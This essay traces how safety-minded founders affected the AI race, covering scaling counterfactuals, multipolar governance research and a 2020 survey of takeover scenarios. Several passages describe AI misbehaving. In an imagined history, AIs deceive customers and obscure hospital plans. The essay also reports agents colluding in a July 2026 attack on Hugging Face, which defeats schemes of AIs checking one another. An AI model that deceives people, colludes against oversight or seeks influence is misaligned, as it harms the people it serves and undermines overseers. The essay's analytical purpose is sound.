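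Two other companies provide a partial check on this. Huawei announced a Chinese model with 200 billion parameters in April 2021, eleven months after GPT-3, and AI21, an Israeli start-up, had one with 178 billion that August. Neither company was known for worrying about AI catastrophe. But both already knew that GPT-3 worked, so the time they took is a lower limit on how long companies would have taken without that knowledge.

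ChatGPT did not require a new breakthrough. Google had shown a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but kept it from the public. Two of the engineers behind Google's chatbots left the company, partly because its caution frustrated them, and their start-up Character.AI opened a chatbot to the public in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Meta released a language model for scientists in November and withdrew it after three days of complaints about invented facts. With this many people trying, another chatbot would probably have become popular within about a year if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT.

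OpenAI could easily have released ChatGPT at another time. Willison recalls a Forbes report that the company nearly didn't release it at all. In an email that Willison also quotes, Altman told OpenAI's board two months before the launch that one approach would help to "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to get funded, but ChatGPT had the opposite effect.

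| Step | Who took it | Who else was close | Guess at the delay without OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Facebook | None |
| GPT-1, 2018 | OpenAI | Allen Institute for AI, Google | A few months |
| GPT-2, 2019 | OpenAI | Nvidia, Google, Microsoft | 6 to 18 months |
| GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI | Google, Microsoft, Huawei | 1 to 3 years |
| Popular chatbot, 2022 | OpenAI | Character.AI, Google, Meta, Anthropic | Up to a year after a model like GPT-3 |

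Adding up the delays in the last column would overstate the total, because the figure for GPT-3 already includes most of the delay from the smaller models, and a company that started later would have had better chips and could have moved faster. Without OpenAI, its researchers would also have worked somewhere else. Sutskever would presumably have stayed at Google, where he would have had far more computing power but might not have persuaded his managers to use it for one giant model.

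The safety-motivated founders probably brought the commercial race forward by one to three years. An estimate of zero is hard to defend because so few people were willing to gamble on GPT-3, and so is an estimate of ten years, because Google, Microsoft and Huawei had the money and were already training large models. The critics of Anthropic's founders who guess that the race came at least a few years early may be right, but their estimate is at the upper end of what the dates support.

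This estimate leaves out DeepMind's effect on everyone else. DeepMind made AGI respectable, trained many researchers, and showed with AlphaGo that neural networks could do something spectacular. Chinese observers paid particular attention when AlphaGo beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, and their government published its national AI plan two months later. Officials must have started drafting the plan before that match, but perhaps after AlphaGo's victory in Korea the previous year. If DeepMind caused large Chinese and American investments to happen sooner, the total effect could be more than three years, but nobody has worked out how to measure it.

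### An imagined history without the worriers

One member of the effective altruism community tried to answer the question by writing an alternative history. In it, nobody takes the danger of AI seriously, Yudkowsky never influences anyone, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist. Google and Microsoft still develop language models, but as dull products inside their cloud services, with no talk of general intelligence and no rush to make them bigger. Businesses start using the models widely in 2025 for jobs like answering customers' questions and negotiating with suppliers.

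When things go wrong, companies add monitoring software and carry on. A telecom company's AI learns to close complaints by falsely telling customers that an engineer has visited. A hospital's AI writes discharge plans in jargon so that nurses ask fewer questions, and some patients die before anyone notices. Eventually hobbyists discover that larger models trained on more data work much better, and the big companies quietly copy them. Chips have improved in the meantime, so capability rises extremely fast. By the beginning of 2027 this world has roughly caught up with the real one, but hardly anyone has studied how to make AI safe.

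The author says the story isn't evidence. He offers it as a reply to people who assume that AI would have developed more slowly and safely without the safety-motivated laboratories. It does make that assumption look less secure, because a delay is most useful if people spend it on safety research, and people who had never heard of the problem would not have done so. The rapid catch-up is also the "hardware overhang" that Christiano used to defend his colleagues' early scaling.

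But the story ends badly partly because of choices the author could have made differently. Chips become plentiful because the Dutch company ASML, which has a monopoly on the most advanced chip-making machines, has to license its technology to others. That has little to do with whether anyone founded OpenAI. Without the forced licensing, lower demand for AI chips would probably have meant less investment in them, and the delay might have lasted. The author also assumes that researchers would not start to worry as they watched their systems deceive customers and kill patients. In reality, Alan Turing and I. J. Good thought about machines escaping human control long before MIRI existed, and Hinton became alarmed in 2023 after seeing what language models could do.

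The larger difficulty is that the story removes both the worry and the laboratories. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei were already worried when they founded their companies, so judging what they did means asking what would have happened if they had instead put their energy into safety research, regulation or advising existing companies. The delay of one to three years might then have been quite useful, because the small field of safety research would have had more time to grow. But it would also have had weaker models to study, and Anthropic's founders would say that this made the extra time less valuable.

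### How the founders changed the race

Companies would have tried to make chatbots behave even if nobody had feared that AI threatened humanity, because no business wants to sell an abusive product. In 2016, Microsoft took down its Twitter chatbot Tay within a day of releasing it because users had taught it to post racist abuse. But fear of AI influenced how companies solved the problem, since the standard method, learning from human preferences, came from safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind.

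Some of the other practices of 2026 are harder to explain commercially. A company that only wanted satisfied customers would have little reason to publish a report on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, or to let outsiders look for signs that the model was deceiving its developers. Its employees would probably not have signed a statement asking governments to prepare to slow them down. Legislators might have demanded some of this after an accident, but it exists now largely because people who had worried about AI for years ran the companies or worked for them.

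Safety also turned out to help a company compete. Mallaby told Ferriss that Anthropic's culture of trying to be responsible creates loyalty, so its staff tend not to leave for bigger salaries. He thought this was one reason Anthropic was now in the lead, though he had considered it rather kooky three years earlier. He was answering a question about why someone might invest in Anthropic, so he was looking for its strengths. If he is right, people's concern about AI made Anthropic more careful and also helped it build better models, which its rivals then had to match.

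The founders also brought the early strategists' idea of a finishing line into the industry. Mallaby described a conversation with an unnamed head of a laboratory, who accepted that export controls would not hold China back for long but thought the United States needed to stay ahead only until 2028. By then, AI would be building its own successors, progress would go "vertical", and the race would be over: "whoever comes first at that point, that's it." Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson had become an argument for going faster. A company whose head expects the race to end in 2028 will find it much harder to accept falling a year behind for the sake of safety than one that expects to compete for decades.

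## What planning for a single project left unprepared

The idea of a finishing line may also have influenced what people who worried about AI chose to study. If one project was going to settle the future, knowing how to make its AI safe would matter much more than rules for competing companies, ways to check that the companies followed them, or agreements between governments. If researchers did reason this way, they reached the 2020s with theories about a single powerful AI and few plans for a race between laboratories.

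### Early writing about several powers

The early strategists had considered a world with many competitors. Robin Hanson had expected one since at least 2008, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a chapter on such multipolar scenarios. Bostrom assumed that cheap machines able to replace human workers would arrive quickly, with little regulation and strong property rights. Wages would then fall to roughly the cost of the machines, perhaps below what a person needs to live on. Owners of capital would receive all the income, and everyone else would depend on charity or redistribution. If new people and digital minds were entitled to a share of common resources, their numbers would grow until resources ran short.

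This chapter is mostly about life after many parties have advanced AI. It gives little help to two laboratories that are still building it and want to know what to promise each other. Bostrom wrote about that stage elsewhere, including in "Racing to the Precipice", but he explained the dangers of competition in much more detail than how to manage it.

K. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, questioned whether superintelligence would be a single agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed that AI would develop as a growing collection of services, such as translation and engineering design. One service would be developing new services, so AI could speed up AI research without any system having to rewrite itself. In slides from the same year, Drexler contrasted an abrupt takeoff by a self-improving agent with one that might still be fast but that people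 would manage, using long experience with similar systems.

Drexler thought that with many AI systems, some could propose plans while others competed to find the flaws. Developers could make collusion difficult by giving the systems different knowledge and roles, and no memory of earlier dealings. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), a blogger who had discussed the theory with Drexler several times found it important but doubted many of its conclusions. Drexler later accepted that language models had made general agents easier to build than he had expected. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face together, so developers can't assume that AI systems will check one another instead of cooperating. One company could also own all the systems Drexler described, so his theory is only partly about a world of several laboratories.

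Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, addressed that world more directly in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda with sections on how AI races work and how to avoid or end them. He asked, for example, whether a race is always more dangerous when the leader's margin is small, and cited an economic model in which competitors try hardest when they are far apart.

Dafoe guessed that countries would be more likely to cooperate on AI under six conditions:

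- They see great danger in failing to cooperate, or a great deal to gain from cooperating.
- They already trust one another.
- They agree on what counts as compliance.
- They can check compliance easily, publicly and quickly.
- They would not be in much danger if another country cheated.
- They have little to gain from cheating themselves.

Dafoe thought AI compared badly with other fields on the last four. He was more hopeful about trust, because China and the West were getting on fairly well by the standards of an arms race, but that assessment is now out of date. His concern about checking compliance is still relevant, since Anthropic and OpenAI had this difficulty in 2026 when they tried to give evaluators full access without exposing their secrets. He also thought an international agency to set safety standards was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing.

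Andrew Critch approached the subject from the technical side before he wrote his critique of pivotal acts. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) argued that even if one group learned to control one powerful AI, the situation would not stay that simple. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about what to do with the system. The creators could make money by selling copies, and other research groups would see what it could do and try to build their own.

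Critch and Krueger therefore sorted research by how many people and how many AI systems it dealt with. For a world with many of both, they proposed, among other things, working out which developers had enough computing power to need oversight. They warned that if a regulator publishes a threshold, many developers will stop just below it, much as drivers stay close to the speed limit.

### What the field paid for

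The works by Drexler, Dafoe, and Critch and Krueger all appeared in 2018 or later. By then DeepMind was eight years old, and OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars.

Before that, the field was tiny and mostly technical. Farquhar (2017), in *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, estimated that spending on AI safety was about $6.6 million in 2016, twice the $3.3 million of 2015, with the largest share going to MIRI. Farquhar's article for AI Impacts adds that budgets for AI strategy, the part of the field most likely to study races and governments, grew by only about 20 per cent. The doubling in total spending overstates the field's growth, because several researchers had moved from nonprofits and universities to DeepMind and OpenAI, where they cost more but did not necessarily produce more.

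In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a grant of $10 million a year, mainly to influence that one laboratory. The annual amount was one and a half times what the whole field had spent in 2016.

The technical research had a similar emphasis. Critch and Krueger reviewed five research agendas from 2014 to 2018, including two from MIRI and one whose first author was Dario Amodei. They found that four did not directly address AI systems that serve several stakeholders. The fifth arguably did, in a section on law and ethics. This suggests that the agendas gave little attention to a world of several AI companies, but it doesn't establish it, because a single company's product can also have several stakeholders. Even Critch and Krueger, who wanted to broaden the subject, devoted 12 of their 29 research directions to one person using one system, and only 4 to many people using many systems.

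Very few people worked on governance. In a 2017 talk, Dafoe called for urgent research on a "grand strategy" for AI. When he was interviewed for 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, his new centre at Oxford had almost a dozen people. His 2018 agenda described scholarly attention to the subject as "negligible", and the centre's annual report, GovAI (2018), said the field was in its infancy. Dafoe was trying to recruit researchers, so he had some reason to emphasise the neglect, but a dozen people is few for a problem involving several governments and some of the world's largest companies.

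This neglect occurred even though many of the people who would run or advise the competing laboratories had discussed the danger of a race years before it became intense. In January 2017, Demis Hassabis said that developers should avoid a "harmful race to the finish where corner-cutting starts happening", and Dafoe later showed this remark to an audience of AI researchers. In his agenda, Dafoe thanks Amodei, Bostrom, Holden Karnofsky and Eliezer Yudkowsky, among many others. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), a report on coordination between great powers, lists two MIRI staff among the participants, along with Tom Brown, who was then at Google Brain and later helped found Anthropic.

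The people who planned for a single project had built very little to deal with a race between laboratories. The team that became METR tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023, in one of the first outside checks of a new model for dangerous abilities. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint safety forum that July, and Anthropic published its scaling policy in September. California passed SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in 2025. So most of the practical work on agreements, audits and regulation began after ChatGPT had started the commercial race.

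### What researchers feared in 2020

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett's *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) gives some idea of how opinion was changing. In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers, mainly at the leading organisations for AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* contrasts this group with the broader range of AI experts in earlier surveys.

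Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and then to say how likely it was that each of these had happened:

| Scenario | What happens | Does it need several developers or powers? |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence" | One hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world | No, though a race could lead to it |
| Influence-seeking AIs | Developers accidentally train several AIs to seek influence, and people permanently lose control | No, since one company could train them all |
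| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue what is easy to measure instead of what people care about | No, though competition could make it worse |
| War | AI leads to or worsens a war between people | Yes |
| Misuse | Somebody deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe | No |

The median probability respondents gave each of the five scenarios was between 10 and 12.5 per cent, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20 per cent. Medians don't have to add up to 100. Respondents disagreed a lot, even though the medians were similar. A quarter of them put the single hostile AI at 5 per cent or less and a quarter at 20 per cent or more, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

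The survey supports the charge of neglect. The researchers who ran it noted that the single hostile AI had received far more scrutiny than the other scenarios, although respondents now thought them all about equally likely. Nearly all the other scenarios had become prominent only in the previous four years or so. Of the respondents, 69 per cent thought the single hostile AI less likely than they had in their first year in the field.

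But the survey did not ask how many laboratories there would be. A respondent could expect ten competing companies and still think one company's AI would take over. The median respondent gave a combined 50 per cent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control, so most of these researchers still worried about the problem MIRI started with. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt".

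### Probability times leverage

Strategists can neglect the world they expect for a reason that sounds sensible. To do as much good as possible, they multiply the probability of each world by how much difference their work would make in it, then work on the world with the larger product. In the table, which uses invented figures, "leverage" means how much one researcher's work would improve the outcome if that world came about.

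| World | Probability | Leverage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One project | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| Several laboratories | 0.7 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Several laboratories, if leverage is really 5 | 0.7 | 5 | 3.5 |

According to the first two rows, the researcher should prepare for one project even though several laboratories are more than twice as likely. With leverages of 10 and 2, this holds as long as the chance of a single project is above one in six. But if she has underestimated her leverage in a world of several laboratories, and it is actually 5, she should prepare for that world instead. The same is true for any leverage there above about 4.3.

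The method is sound, but it depends heavily on leverage, which is much harder to estimate than it looks. It is also a method for one person and can mislead a whole field, because the first researcher on a problem usually achieves more than the hundredth. Suppose the second person to work on either world does half as much good as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. The first two researchers should still prepare for one project, where their products are 3 and 1.5. The third should prepare for several laboratories, where the first person's product is 1.4, because a third person on one project would add only 1. As the field grows, a little under a third of its researchers should be preparing for several laboratories, even with the original, pessimistic leverage of 2. Concentrating on one project therefore made more sense for a handful of people in 2005 than for the larger field of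 2016.

### Why a crowded world looks hopeless

If there is only one project, it is easy to see how one researcher could matter. She solves a problem, the project uses her solution, and the future goes well. With several companies and governments, she might spend five years helping to write a standard that makes each company slightly more careful. Hundreds of other people will have worked on it too, and nobody will be able to say what would have happened without her. Even so, her contribution may not be small, because a modest improvement can apply to every laboratory at once.

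A world with many powerful companies also doesn't necessarily have many people working on how to restrain them. In 2018 thousands of engineers were building AI products, while Dafoe's centre had about a dozen people. The early strategists may have confused the number of competitors with the number of people doing the work the strategists would have done themselves.

Their skills suited mathematics and programming better than politics, and they could easily have assumed that because they had little influence, no one else could have much either. MIRI, for example, was surprised in 2023 by how well the public and policymakers responded. Its earlier low expectations might have been wrong, though ChatGPT had also made people much more willing to listen.

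Still, leverage in a political world may be low. DeepMind tried for three years to get independent oversight from Google and failed, and Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board did not keep the company a nonprofit. The accord that the leading companies signed in 2026 had no penalties. Nobody has shown that the right figure is closer to 5 than to 2. The figure of 10 for leverage in a world with one project could also be too high, since MIRI concluded in 2020 that its main research effort had largely failed. If that figure were 4, the product would be 1.2, and several laboratories would have deserved more attention from the start.

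### In defence of the early researchers

The example is unfair to alignment researchers in one respect, because it treats preparing for one project and preparing for several as separate jobs. Any laboratory that builds a very powerful AI needs to know how to control it, however many competitors it has. Suppose alignment research has a leverage of 10 if there is one project and 3 if there are several, which gives it a total value of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 3 = 5.1. On the more generous estimate, work on agreements between laboratories has a leverage of 5 if there are several projects and none if there is one, so its total value is 0.7 × 5 = 3.5, still less than that of alignment research.

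Even a perfect agreement between companies would only provide more time, and somebody would still have to use that time to solve the technical problem. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the early researchers should have dropped alignment.

In 2010 there was hardly anyone to make agreements with. DeepMind was new, no government saw AGI as a serious possibility, and a small nonprofit that asked for a treaty would not have got one. It was reasonable then to study the problem that a few people could study alone. People could also hope that governments would cooperate once the danger became clear. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol, which countries signed in 1987, only 14 years after scientists discovered that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer.

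But 14 years is a long time in AI. If governments had started when *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 and taken as long, they would have finished in 2028. Critch and Krueger also describe how cooperation can come too late. In May 2010 competing traders' algorithms interacted and made American share prices collapse within minutes, and in the First World War generals used tactics that machine guns had made obsolete.

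The defence is much weaker after about 2014. By then Google had bought DeepMind, and the people who worried about AI included billionaires and heads of laboratories. Altman and Musk had much more influence than MIRI, but in 2015 they agreed to hold back a public letter on regulation until OpenAI was under way.

### What carried over

The early technical work that proved most useful to competing laboratories was cheap and helped them sell products. Learning from human preferences met both conditions, so every major developer adopted some version of it. Alignment is necessary whether there is a single project or a race, but a solution that works in one case may not suit the other. A safety method that takes two years to apply may be fine for a project with a long lead, but a company two months ahead of its rivals will be reluctant to use it.

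The theory of races also carried over, reappearing in the laboratory employees' statement of 2026. Dafoe's questions about verification became practical problems for outside evaluators. Lawmakers adopted the idea of using computing power to decide whom to regulate, and SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Critch and Krueger's warning about developers who stop just short of a threshold applies directly to this one.

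Yudkowsky's plan for an AI that would work out what all of humanity wanted has been much less useful, because no company in a close race is in a position to choose a goal for the whole world. MIRI's ideal of a secretive project with a long lead did not suit a race either, because secrecy makes rivals nervous and keeps evaluators out. OpenAI's promise to stop and assist a careful rival was written for a race with a clear leader. Open Philanthropy's influence at OpenAI did not extend to the competitors that OpenAI's staff and founders later started.

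Several practical questions had hardly any answers when the laboratories needed them. The laboratories did not know how to prove to a rival that their safeguards worked without revealing how good their models were, what a careful company should do when a careless one was about to overtake it, or whether American antitrust law would let them agree to slow down. A lawyer could have started on the last question in 2010 without knowing anything about how AGI would work, since the Sherman Act dates from 1890.
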